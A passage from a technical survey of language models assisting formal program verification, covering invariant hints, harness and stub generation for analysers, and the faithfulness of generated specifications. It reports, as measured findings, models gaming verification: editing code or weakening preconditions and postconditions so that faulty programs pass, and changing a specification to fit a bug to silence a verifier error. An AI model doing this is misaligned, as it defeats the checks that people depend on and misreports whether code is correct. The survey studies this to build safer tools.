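Suppose a programmer mistakenly makes the loop add 3 to s instead of 2, and a model suggests the hint s = 2i. After one iteration, s is 3 and i is 1, so the hint is false. A verifier that assumes the hint without proving it discards the run at that point. Only runs with n = 0 reach the end of the program, and s = 2n is true for those, so the verifier approves the faulty program. A verifier that has to prove the hint before using it finds the case where s = 3 and i = 1 and rejects the hint.

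Quokka, the system that Wei and colleagues built, therefore runs two checks on each hint. One tries to prove the hint without assuming it, and the other tries to prove the goal while assuming it. Quokka combines the results like this:

- *Proved:* the verifier proves the hint, and also proves the goal under the assumption that the hint is true.
- *Refuted:* the verifier finds a run that satisfies the hint but violates the goal.
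- *Undecided:* neither of these happens.

A refutation is valid even if the hint is false, because assuming the hint can only rule out runs, so any run that still fails would also fail without it. For the faulty loop, a model might suggest i ≤ 5, which is wrong for large n. The run with n = 1 still satisfies that hint and ends with s = 3 instead of 2, which exposes a real error. Wei and colleagues prove that every "proved" or "refuted" result is correct as long as the verifier is sound.

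The hint must also leave the program unchanged. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value, so a hint written as `s = 2*i` instead of `s == 2*i` would overwrite s. Quokka rejects such expressions before running the verifier.

When a tool follows these rules, a wrong hint only wastes time. The same is true of wrong advice about improving a hint. For example, when Frama-C cannot prove a condition, LORIS, the system of Li, Yan and colleagues, has the model explain step by step why the condition should hold. A second model session translates each step into a formula, and a solver tests the formulas. In the loop with the missing upper limit, the model had reasoned that j > m implies j = m + 1. The solver rejected that step, and the model then added the missing limit.

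Li, Yan and colleagues checked 108 of the translations by hand and found 90 correct. In some of the others, the model had turned the assignment x = x + 1 into an equation, which no number satisfies. Such a mistake can make LORIS flag a correct step or miss a wrong one. But Frama-C checks the final invariants without this feedback, so a bad translation can delay or prevent a proof but cannot get a false invariant accepted.

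The feedback was still useful. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five attempts, and 882 of the 2,141 successful attempts needed feedback. A successful attempt took 56 seconds and cost about four cents on average.

Researchers can also train models on wrong invariants, because the verifier reliably rejects them. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, defined 26 ways to damage a correct invariant, such as deleting a clause or shifting a limit by one. They kept a damaged version only if Dafny reported an error, and discarded it if the program still verified or Dafny timed out. They then trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, on these examples and on others with the invariant removed entirely. This raised the share of 472 test programs that the model could get verified on its first attempt from 8.1% to 50.8%.

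### Valid hints that do not help

An invariant can pass its own check and still not help prove the goal. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the goal is x ≠ 700. The invariant x > 0 is valid but useless. A much better one is that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, which rules out 700 because 700 is a multiple of 7.

Wei and colleagues measured the validity and usefulness of invariants on 866 C programs from a verification competition. Each of nine models proposed one invariant per program, and the verifier UAutomizer had up to 1.2 times its original solving time to prove it. UAutomizer confirmed 342 invariants (39%) from the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 710 (82%) from the strongest, GPT-5.2. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, the models' hints led to solutions for only 5 to 21 programs that UAutomizer had not solved alone. With 500 seconds, they added at most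 one.

The last result partly reflects the choice of programs. UAutomizer can find invariants itself, and Wei and colleagues concentrated on programs it could solve, to measure how much faster it became. They also tried 47 programs it had failed to solve in ten minutes. With hints from GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 24 of them. A good hint can therefore make a hard proof possible, but the number of valid invariants is a poor measure of how often this happens.

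Programs that use pointers need many more hints. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. It needs explicit instructions to replace a description such as "a linked list starts here" with its definition, or the reverse. It also needs calls to lemmas, proved facts such as the rule that two adjoining list segments form one longer segment.

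Each model received every function with three different descriptions of what it should do, one in English and two in formal notation. VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 results (31%). The rate was 51% for functions with fairly simple uses of memory but only 11% for functions with loops. Fan, Tran and colleagues then took 354 failed results from 50 functions and repaired them by hand, recording 1,652 errors. The main groups were:

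| Where the error was | Errors | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to unfold or fold definitions, and similar statements | 767 | 58% missing, 31% redundant |
| Preconditions, postconditions and definitions | 381 | 56% failed during verification, 44% had syntax or type errors |
| Lemmas and calls to them | 331 | 62% missing calls, 23% redundant |
| Loop invariants | 61 | 25% too weak, 20% missing, 20% too strong |

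One of the weak invariants was for a loop that sets ten array elements to zero. It specified the array's length but not that the first i elements were already zero, so VeriFast could not prove the final result. A missing invariant has the same effect. An invariant that is too strong requires more than the loop guarantees, so it fails at the start or during an iteration. All three mistakes stop the proof, so none of them makes VeriFast approve a faulty function.

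Only 102 of the 1,652 errors (6%) were logically wrong or insufficient statements. Another 383 were syntax or type errors, and the remaining 1,167 were missing or mishandled details that VeriFast needs for its automatic reasoning. Fan, Tran and colleagues chose functions that the models had handled badly, so these figures come from difficult cases.

### When nothing checks the guess

The same kinds of mistake become dangerous if a system uses a model's conclusion directly. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models do the work of the analysis tool. For each point in a program, abstract interpretation computes a range that contains every value a variable can have there. For s in the example loop, the range at the top of the loop starts as [0, 0] and grows to [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on. To avoid continuing forever,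 the analysis then jumps to [0, ∞), a step called widening. The result is correct, but it does not show that s = 2i.

The models attempted this calculation for 22 programs, and UAutomizer then checked whether each range was wide enough. When working through each program one statement at a time, Gemini 2.0 Flash got every point right in 20 programs and GPT-4o in 13. In a second version of the task, the models first wrote an equation for each point and then solved the equations. GPT-4o wrote correct equations for 19 programs but reached a correct and complete solution for only 8. Some models skipped widening, applied steps in the wrong order, or gave a result that their steps did not support.

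These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But how a system handles a wrong answer doesn't depend on the model's score. If a variable can be 6 and the model gives its range as [8, 10], UAutomizer rejects the range. A system without that check could use the range to conclude, wrongly, that code handling the value 6 never runs.

Checking every hint is still not enough if the model can also change the code or its contract, as it sometimes did in RAINFALL. Fan, Tran and colleagues allowed edits to both, and the models changed the code's behaviour in 246 of the 2,727 results (9%). In 143 of these, the change caused a compiler error, which is easy to notice. Most of the others were small edits, such as adding or deleting an `if` statement. The models also weakened the precondition or postcondition in 116 results and changed the contract's meaning in some other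 way in 90.

If a model weakened the goal of the example loop from s = 2n to s ≥ 0, the invariant s ≥ 0, which is useless for proving the original goal, would be enough to prove the new one. Every check would pass, even for the faulty loop that adds 3. Forbidding all edits would prevent this, but Fan, Tran and colleagues point out that some programs can be verified only after someone changes the code or strengthens the contract.

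## Environment assumptions: when the model writes the program being analysed

A false loop invariant does little harm because a verifier checks it against the real loop. But an analyser treats a harness as part of the program, so it has no basis for rejecting one that leaves out inputs that really occur.

Checking the harness against the real program is rarely feasible. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that it would require a precise analysis of the whole program, and people write harnesses because such an analysis is impractical.

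### Which runs a harness has to keep

Write P for the real program and H for the harness together with the code it calls. Let Bad(P) and Bad(H) be the sets of runs in which a particular error occurs. An analyser that finds no error has shown that Bad(H) is empty. The result carries over to the real program only if

Bad(P) ≠ ∅ ⇒ Bad(H) ≠ ∅

If the real program can fail in this way, the harness must be able to fail in this way too. The safest way to ensure this is to include, for every run in Bad(P), a harness run with the same relevant inputs and the same error. The harness may leave out harmless runs. It may also include runs that the real program never has, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a bug.

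Reporting a bug requires only one failing run that the real program can perform, so a harness can be good for finding bugs even if it is useless for ruling them out. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a bug finder in which a model cuts a program down to the code that leads to one suspicious statement. The model replaces other branches with `if(0)` and makes irrelevant functions return fixed values. This removes many runs, which is acceptable when the aim is to find one that fails. Finding no error in the reduced program would be very weak evidence that the full program is safe.

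For the same reason, the number of harnesses that compile is a poor measure of their quality. A harness can compile and still leave out runs in which an error occurs. *HarnessLLM* (2026) presents a system that generated 294 harnesses from the test suites of nine Rust libraries. All of them were syntactically correct, but the better evidence that they are useful for finding bugs is that they uncovered six real memory errors.

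*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to code that a model has seen only in part. It calls each way of filling in the missing code a completion. A claim that a bug exists needs at least one admissible completion in which the bug occurs, while a claim that no bug exists must hold in every admissible completion.

The analysis then depends heavily on which completions count as admissible. Liu, Li and colleagues discuss an AI-generated report of a buffer overflow in cURL, a data-transfer library. The code checks that a string's stated length is below 40, then copies the string into a 40-byte buffer. If the function that supplies the string could be anything, it might give a length of 20 for a string too long for the buffer, and the copy would overflow. The real function gives the correct length, so the report was wrong.

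### A negative number that passes the check

The Android driver that could receive negative numbers shows the opposite mistake. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```c
int items[16];
/* value[] holds 64-bit numbers supplied by the user */
if (value[0] > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = value[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
```

The check can let n exceed 16. If an attacker sends −4,294,967,279, which is −(2^32 − 17), the number passes the check because it is not greater than 16. The variable n has only 32 bits, and converting the number to 32 bits adds 2^32, which gives 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, past the last element of the array, `items[15]`.

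An earlier filter based on language models and a human reviewer both overlooked this bug, although the vendor had already published a patch for it. A model that writes a harness can make the same mistake in code:

```c
value[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
```

With this line, Eva, the part of Frama-C that computes ranges of possible values, finds that n is at most 16 and rules out the error. Bad(H) is empty, but Bad(P) contains the attacker's run.

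### How EVIDENT limits and checks the harness

Li, Zhou and colleagues built EVIDENT to prevent such mistakes. It filters warnings from static detectors, which scan large programs for possible bugs and raise many false alarms. Each warning lists the untrusted input, the operation that might fail (the sink), the path the data takes between them and the chain of function calls. The model cannot change any of this. It picks a function in the chain as the starting point, builds the objects the driver needs and connects them. EVIDENT joins this setup code to the driver's real code, which is prepared with the kernel's own build settings.

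The main restriction is that the model decides where a numeric input enters, but not which values it can take. The model writes `x = abstract_value(x);`, and EVIDENT lets x take every value of its C type. For `value[0]`, this is every 64-bit integer, including the attacker's. The model can still choose specific pointers and callbacks, since the driver needs them to run. The model is not allowed to clear a whole object at once, because that would set numeric fields to zero without anyone choosing that value.

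If the harness starts late in the call chain, it skips checks that earlier functions make on the input. Skipping them can only add runs to the analysis, so it may leave a false alarm in place but cannot hide a bug.

The setup code can still remove runs by accident. EVIDENT therefore makes three checks, and the mistakes in this table all come from harnesses that models wrote:

| Check | Mistake in a generated harness | Sign that EVIDENT looks for |
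|---|---|---|
| Input range | The setup code returned early if an index was too large | Some values of an input disappear before the driver's code starts |
| Sink reachability | An object had the wrong layout, so the analysis stopped at an invalid read | The analysis never reaches the sink |
| Path reachability | A callback was missing, so the driver took a fallback route | The analysis skips a step on the data's path but reaches a later one |

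The second mistake is easy to misread as success because Eva finished normally and raised no alarm at the sink. It raised none only because its analysis never reached the sink.

When a check fails, the model receives the details and can repair the harness. EVIDENT then gives one of three outcomes:

- `not_a_bug`: the harness passed every check, and Eva ruled out the error.
- `still_a_bug`: the harness passed, but Eva could not rule out the error. The bug may or may not be real.
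- `unresolved`: no harness passed, or Eva produced no usable result.

Only `not_a_bug` removes a warning, and a person still has to look at the others.

### Results on 200 driver warnings

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with two systems in which a language model makes the final decision: BugLens, an earlier warning filter, and Codex, a general coding agent that could search the complete kernel source. They also tested Codex with instructions to prioritise avoiding missed bugs. Each system judged every warning three times, and the majority outcome counted.

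| Model | System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Confirmed bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, cautious | 123 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |
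| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |

EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms without removing a confirmed bug. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it removed more false alarms but also 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT's overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 71.0% against 73.0% to 76.5%. Accuracy counts a hidden bug the same as a false alarm that someone has to read, but in a security filter the hidden bug usually does far more harm.

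In further tests with GPT-5.5, the system removed 116 false alarms but also 9 confirmed bugs when the model chose the input values itself and EVIDENT made no checks. In 8 of those 9 cases, the model had made an input range too narrow. Requiring `abstract_value` cut the number of lost bugs to 1, and EVIDENT's checks caught the harness error behind that one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 make the final decision from the finished harnesses and Eva's results. It removed 98 false alarms, fewer than EVIDENT did alone, and dismissed 4 confirmed bugs. In 3 of those 4 cases, it reasoned incorrectly about C's integer handling, which also makes the driver bug so easy to miss.

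The weaker models mainly left more warnings unresolved. Across the three weaker models, six confirmed bugs ended as unresolved warnings because no harness passed the checks. EVIDENT kept those warnings, so using a weaker model meant more work for the reviewer but hid no bugs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues state that passing the checks does not prove that the harness keeps the error reachable whenever the real program can reach it. The input check, for example, tests each number separately, so it could pass a harness with the line `if (count != size) return 0;` before the driver call. Both numbers could still take every value of their types, but the harness would leave out every run in which they differ, including one where `count` is larger than `size` and a buffer overflows. Similarly, the path check confirms that the analysis reaches the reported steps, but not that a single run passes through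 all of them. The checks also assume that the model is trying to do the task properly.

The test that found no missed bugs was also narrow. Of the 40 bugs, 39 came from one detector and two groups of drivers, and 40 is too small a sample to show that the true miss rate is zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues developed the checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses and the checks did not change afterwards. The comparison with BugLens and Codex is stronger evidence, since all the systems were tested on the same bugs.

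Most of the false alarms that EVIDENT kept came from executions that the real program does not allow or from Eva's limited precision. With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. In 22, Eva could not use a safety condition in the code. In 21, a simplified model of a called function omitted a guarantee of the real function, and in 9, the harness skipped a check made by a caller. Some cases had more than one cause.

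### Stubs built from contracts

Stubs, like harnesses, can exclude real runs of the program from the analysis. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a loop writes records to a ten-element array and continues while `i <= n`, when the condition should be `i < n`. The value of `n` comes from a function that a stub replaces. If the stub returns only numbers below 10, every write stays inside the array and the analysis passes. If it can also return 10, as the real function can, the loop writes past the end and the analyser finds the bug.

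A contract offers a principled way to decide what a stub may return. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, added such stubs to ESBMC, a model checker that unrolls loops. The method has two steps:

1. *Enforce.* ESBMC runs the real function from every state that satisfies the precondition. It checks that the postcondition holds at the end and that the function changed only the variables its contract lists.
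2. *Replace.* At each call, ESBMC checks the precondition and then skips the function body. It gives the listed variables and the result every combination of values that the postcondition permits.

Let s₀ be the program's state before the call and f(s₀) the state after the real function has run. The stub can produce any state in the set

A(s₀) = { s : Pre(s₀) ∧ Post(s₀, s) }

If the first step succeeds, f(s₀) satisfies the postcondition and is therefore in A(s₀). The real outcome is then always one of the stub's outcomes, so if the caller can fail with the real function, it can also fail with the stub. This is the carry-over condition, which the tool proves here, whereas EVIDENT could only check for common violations.

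The function `highest` can show both kinds of contract error. Suppose every reading is between 0 and 120, and the caller uses the result as an index into a 121-entry table. The full contract requires the result to be one of the readings, so the lookup is safe. Without the last `ensures` line, the stub could return 5000, which is higher than every reading. Because this contract is too permissive, ESBMC would raise a false alarm about an invalid lookup that the real program never makes.

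Now suppose the table has only 101 entries, and a model adds the false promise that the result is at most 100. The stub never returns 110, so the caller passes verification, although the real program can read past the end of the table. The Enforce step prevents this. A reading of 110 makes `highest` break the promise, so ESBMC rejects the contract before any caller can rely on it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as a proposition. If the Enforce step succeeds at unrolling limit b, then every counterexample that ESBMC would find at that limit with the function's full body also appears when the stub replaces the body. The reverse need not hold, because a weak contract can cause false alarms. The proposition is about properties of the variables that the contract leaves unchanged. One of the underlying theorems, which they proved in Lean, covers any property that holds in all the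 states in A(s₀).

The guarantee has several conditions:

- It covers only runs within the unrolling limit, unless unwinding assertions show that no run goes further.
- The program must be sequential. An interrupt handler could read a value that the function changes and then restores, but ESBMC compares only the states before and after the function.
- The function must not make undeclared changes to dynamically allocated memory or to global pointers, because the Enforce step does not check those. A function that adds a node to a linked list could pass with an incomplete list of changes, and its stub would then leave the change out.

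The Lean proofs use a simplified model without loops or C's memory rules, and the step from the proofs to the proposition is an argument on paper. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested the real tool on five altered versions of a small example. Analysing the full program exposed two faults. The contract method detected both, along with an undeclared change to a global variable that the full analysis had missed, but it raised one false alarm after the researchers weakened a postcondition.

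Stubs can make an otherwise impractical analysis possible. For one routine in an implementation of the encryption standard ML-KEM, ESBMC did not finish within ten minutes when it analysed every call in full, but it took 105 seconds when it used contracts as stubs. But many existing contracts are too weak for this. Of 197 contracts in the same library, 68 had no postcondition, so an analysis of the caller would have no information about what those functions had computed.

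No such guarantee exists if nobody has checked the real function, or if there is no source code to check because the function belongs to hardware or a closed library. Kolyakov and colleagues counted 1,456 stand-ins for functions in their survey of verification setups. About half were verified contracts, but 572 were definitions written directly in the harness files.

### Tracing a counterexample back to its callers

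*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which a language model writes a contract for every function. The system then checks each function separately, using stubs for some of the functions it calls. In one example, `read_u32` reads four bytes starting at a pointer p. The language model first proposes the precondition that p is not null. The model checker then finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes.

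The counterexample could mean that the program has a bug or that the precondition is too loose. BMC-Agent investigates in four stages:

1. It replaces the stubs with the real functions and repeats the analysis with the same inputs. If the error disappears, a stub had returned something impossible.
2. It asks a solver whether a caller can supply those inputs, and works upwards through the program one call at a time.
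3. A model writes a small program, called a reproducer, that starts from the highest caller and tries to trigger the error. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. A crash in the setup code does not count.
4. Fixed rules remove known kinds of artefact, and a model then judges whether the remaining situations could occur on a real device.

The callers of `read_u32` check the length of the data first, so no caller can supply the inputs in the counterexample. The model therefore tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function passes verification.

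Sun, Liu and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written with substantial help from language models. The model checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. After the first three stages, 161 distinct problems remained for the final judgment, and BMC-Agent reported 43. Reading the source code confirmed 21 of these (49%). FM-Agent, which uses a language model's reasoning instead of a model checker, reported 120 problems in the same code, of which 20 (17%) were real.

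The later stages help find bugs as well as discard bad reports. On 47 of the functions, the full system found 11 confirmed bugs. It found 7 without the reproducer and only 1 without the final judgment, because the system also uses that judgment to identify which contracts need repair.

BMC-Agent has also found bugs in established software. By November 23, 2026, Linux developers had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun, Liu and colleagues proposed. In eleven other projects, the researchers confirmed 68 defects by reviewing the source. These results are good evidence that many of the reported bugs are real, but they do not show how many the system missed.

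### Assumptions that are too tight

Each of the four stages starts from a counterexample. An assumption that is too loose adds runs, and if one of them fails, BMC-Agent has a counterexample to trace and execute. But if an assumption is so tight that it removes the only failing run, the model checker reports success and BMC-Agent has nothing to trace.

BMC-Agent guards against some of these errors when it tightens a contract. A solver checks whether any known caller can violate the new condition, and BMC-Agent rejects the change if one can, as it did for 95 proposed changes on VibeOS. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that if no known caller can violate the new condition, the change keeps every counterexample that those callers and the real called functions can produce.

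That guarantee does not cover unknown callers. Other programs can call `read_u32`, and one of them could pass it a two-byte buffer. Every caller in the analysed code meets the precondition of four readable bytes, but the precondition excludes that run from the analysis. Whether this is a bug depends on the function's contract with its users, which may not be clear from the code alone.

To measure how often tight assumptions hide bugs, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues put 60 published vulnerabilities back into embedded operating systems. Without a special procedure, Codex wrote harnesses and stubs that exposed 17 of them. Inaccurate assumptions about the surrounding code caused 14 of the 43 misses.

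AutoSOUP starts with very loose assumptions and adds one only to remove a particular alarm. A model then compares the new assumption with the code's callers. If a caller can break the assumption and trigger the error, AutoSOUP reports a bug. In its narrower setting, it exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities, and inaccurate assumptions caused only 2 of the misses. In a setting that included more of the surrounding files, it exposed 39, and inaccurate assumptions caused none of the misses. The comparison with callers is not a sound check because it relies on a model's reading of the code and on a list of callers that may be incomplete.

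People make the same kind of mistake. In the human-written unit proofs that missed some known memory errors, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues found that 22% of the assumptions about variables limited the size of a buffer, which can easily hide an overflow. Kolyakov and colleagues found that 63% of the setups in their survey restricted the inputs, and that 8 harnesses had conditions that excluded ordinary cases or failed to separate out the special ones.

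One of those 8 belongs to a Rust library for x86-64 processors. The harness was meant to separate addresses that should make the program stop with an error from those that should not. Its condition was that an address differs from A or differs from B. Since A and B are different, this is true of every address, so the proof about addresses that should not cause an error covers none. Kani still reports that the verification succeeded.

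## Specifications: testing a formal text against what was wanted

ESBMC's Enforce step can show that a contract matches a function's body, but not that it matches what people wanted. Still, someone who could not write the full specification can often give the right answer for a particular case, or recognise a wrong one. People can use such cases to test the specification before relying on it.

### Four ways to miss what people wanted

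Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) where the people who want the program consider x a valid input and y an acceptable output for it. Let S be the set of pairs that a specification's precondition and postcondition allow. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls the specification faithful if S = R.

Nobody can list all of R, but a specification can differ from it in only four ways, and each has its own test. The examples in this table use the function `highest`, which returns the highest of n temperature readings.

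| Test | Example | A faithful specification | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Readings of −5, −3 and −8 | Accepts it | Precondition too strict |
| Invalid input | An empty list | Rejects it | Precondition too permissive |
| Right output | −3 for those readings | Accepts it | Postcondition too strict |
| Wrong output | 0 for those readings | Rejects it | Postcondition too permissive |

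Of these mistakes, only a precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too permissive can make a verifier approve a faulty program. Successful verification shows that the postcondition accepts the program's output f(x) for every input x that the precondition accepts. People want to know that f(x) is right for every valid x, which follows if the precondition accepts every valid input and the postcondition accepts no wrong output.

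A single bug shows both dangers. Suppose a programmer starts `highest` with `int m = 0` instead of `int m = a[0]`. The function still works if any reading is zero or above, but on a freezing day it returns 0 whatever the sensors report. The full specification exposes the bug, because 0 is not one of the readings. Either of these changes to the specification hides it:

- The postcondition requires only that no reading is higher than the result. For −5, −3 and −8, it accepts 0.
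- The precondition requires every reading to be at least 0. The faulty function then meets even the full postcondition, since it is correct on all the inputs that remain.

Testing valid input that includes freezing temperatures exposes the overly strict precondition. The incomplete postcondition is harder to catch. The specification rejects an empty list and accepts the valid readings 3, 7 and 5. For those readings, it accepts the right output, 7, and rejects the wrong output 5, because 7 is higher. Only a wrong output above 7, such as 9, shows that the specification doesn't require the output to be in the list.

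Agarwal and colleagues found the same omission in a specification written by the model Kimi K2.6. The task was to choose four sticks from a list to form a rectangle of a particular shape, but the postcondition required only two pairs of equal lengths. It therefore accepted 12, 12, 1 and 1 for a list whose only lengths were 1 and 10,000.

### Tests from programming contests

That task is one of 581 in the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues published in May 2026, all taken from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A model reads the English problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. A computer can't normally run these logical formulas, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles them into ordinary Rust code. For each test, Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects it. If it can't prove either, the compiled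 code runs and gives the answer.

The official contest tests supply valid inputs and right outputs. For invalid inputs and wrong outputs, Agarwal and colleagues relied on "hacks", which are inputs that rival competitors submit to try to break a program that has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rejects the input, it becomes an invalid-input test. If the input is valid, the attacked program's answer becomes a right-output or wrong-output test, depending on the site's checker. The wrong outputs are therefore plausible, because they come from programs that had looked correct. An average task has 234 tests, and a faithful specification must reject 76 of them.

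Each model worked as an agent with access to Verus and could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on a task. It saw three sample tests, all of them cases the specification should accept.

| Model | Passed all tests that call for acceptance | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
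| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Acceptance tests are not enough, as the gap between the columns shows. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected.

The scores also depended on the number of tests. With no tests, every specification would pass. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the scores that smaller test sets would have given. The first few tests of each kind lowered the scores sharply, and the scores levelled off after roughly 25 to 50 tests of each kind.

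These success rates understate how many specifications would be safe to use, because a specification that doesn't compile cannot mislead anyone. Many specifications from the three weakest models failed this way. GPT-5.3-Codex failed 245 tasks, 54 of them because the specification did not compile. The other 191 specifications compiled but failed a test, and they make up 36% of the model's specifications that compiled. When the model judged its own work, it approved 26% of these 191.

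Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of the failures. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 tasks on which the researchers could also test its programs, and it solved 153 of these (82%) in Python. In one of the failed tasks, each pair of numbers in the output had to have no common factor. The model's postcondition only ruled out pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In the rectangle task, it defined a formula for comparing two rectangles but never used it. The mistakes also varied between runs. In three attempts at all 581 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 439 at least once but only 202 every time.

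Other specifications failed in the safe direction, by ruling out correct solutions. One problem guarantees that at least n − 1 of n given rectangles share a point, and asks for such a point. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex left the guarantee out of the precondition. A program would then have to find such a point even when none exists, so nobody could verify a correct solution. In another task, Gemini wrote a postcondition that was practically a second program, with its own sorting and merging steps. A bug in it rejected the right answer, 13, for an input of two circles. Claude Opus 4.6 described the same result more simply and passed every test.

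### Specifications that copy a bug

The models in Verus-SpecGym were given only the problem. In ordinary software development, the code often exists already, and a model reads it while writing the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when that code might be wrong. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models wrote a Frama-C specification for each program from its code and English requirement, without being told whether the code was correct.

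For a faulty program, a faithful specification makes verification fail. If verification succeeds, Wang, Chen and colleagues put the specification in one of two categories:

- *Weak:* it demands too little to expose the bug.
- *Misled:* it describes what the faulty program does instead of what the requirement asks for.

For the version of `highest` that starts at 0, a weak specification would require that no reading be higher than the result. A misled one would require that the result be the highest value among the readings and 0.

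The table covers only specifications with valid syntax. The "unfaithful" column counts those that did not match the requirement but still made verification fail.

| Model | Valid syntax | Faithful | Unfaithful, program failed | Misled | Weak | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 (9.8%) | 35 (7.1%) | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 (3.7%) | 6 (0.8%) | 303 |
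| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 (7.0%) | 33 (6.4%) | 116 |

Each model produced a confirmed faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, which often wrote specifications too complex for the researchers' tools to classify. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

The categories are approximate because a program assigned them from test runs. On 150 specifications, its labels agreed only moderately with human reviewers' labels, although the reviewers also found more misled specifications than weak ones (48 versus 27). The sum of the two categories is more reliable because it is the number of faulty programs that Frama-C verified.

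That sum is large relative to the number of correct programs that passed. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, Frama-C verified 73 correct programs and 83 faulty ones, so more than half of the successful verifications were for faulty programs. The faulty share was 47% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (69 of 147) and 21% for GPT-5.5 (33 of 159). These shares depend on the mix of programs and would be lower in a collection with fewer bugs, but they show that a successful verification can be weak evidence of correctness when the model that wrote the specification had seen the code.

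Faulty programs passed verification most often when they were simple. Frama-C verified 29 of the 67 faulty programs without branches for which GPT-5.4-mini wrote a valid specification. With specifications from GPT-5.5, it verified none of the 207 faulty programs with nested loops, but this is little reassurance because it also verified only 5 of the 112 correct programs with nested loops.

A specification that copies the code is often the easiest to prove. In one problem, a rhombus of cells starts as a single cell and gains a border at every step, and the program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the number step by step, as the requirement does, and Frama-C could not prove that the two agree. Copying did no harm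 here because the program was correct. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, the copied postcondition would have been wrong but just as easy to prove.

Misled specifications are harder to detect than weak ones. A weak specification accepts many wrong outputs, so a randomly chosen wrong output has a fair chance of exposing it. A misled specification can be very precise. For −5, −3 and −8, the misled version for `highest` accepts only 0, so it rejects every other wrong output as well as the right one. If a tool gets its "right" outputs by running the program, the specification passes every test. Exposing it requires an answer that comes from the requirement rather than the code, such as a person's remark that the highest of these readings is −3.

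Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models draft the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, and showed them the code only afterwards. This helped surprisingly little. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Adding rounds of repair, with feedback from Frama-C and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251, although the same repairs raised its number of verified correct programs from 110 to 166. When verification fails, the specification and the code may disagree, but the failure doesn't show which is wrong, and a model can remove the error message by changing the specification to fit the bug.

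### Mutated programs

Mutation testing looks for weak specifications without needing known right answers. A tool makes a small change to the program, and the verifier checks the changed version, called a mutant, against the same specification. The mutant is a negative control, a deliberately faulty program that a working check must reject. For example, if a mutant of the correct `highest` starts at 0 and still passes, the specification is too weak.

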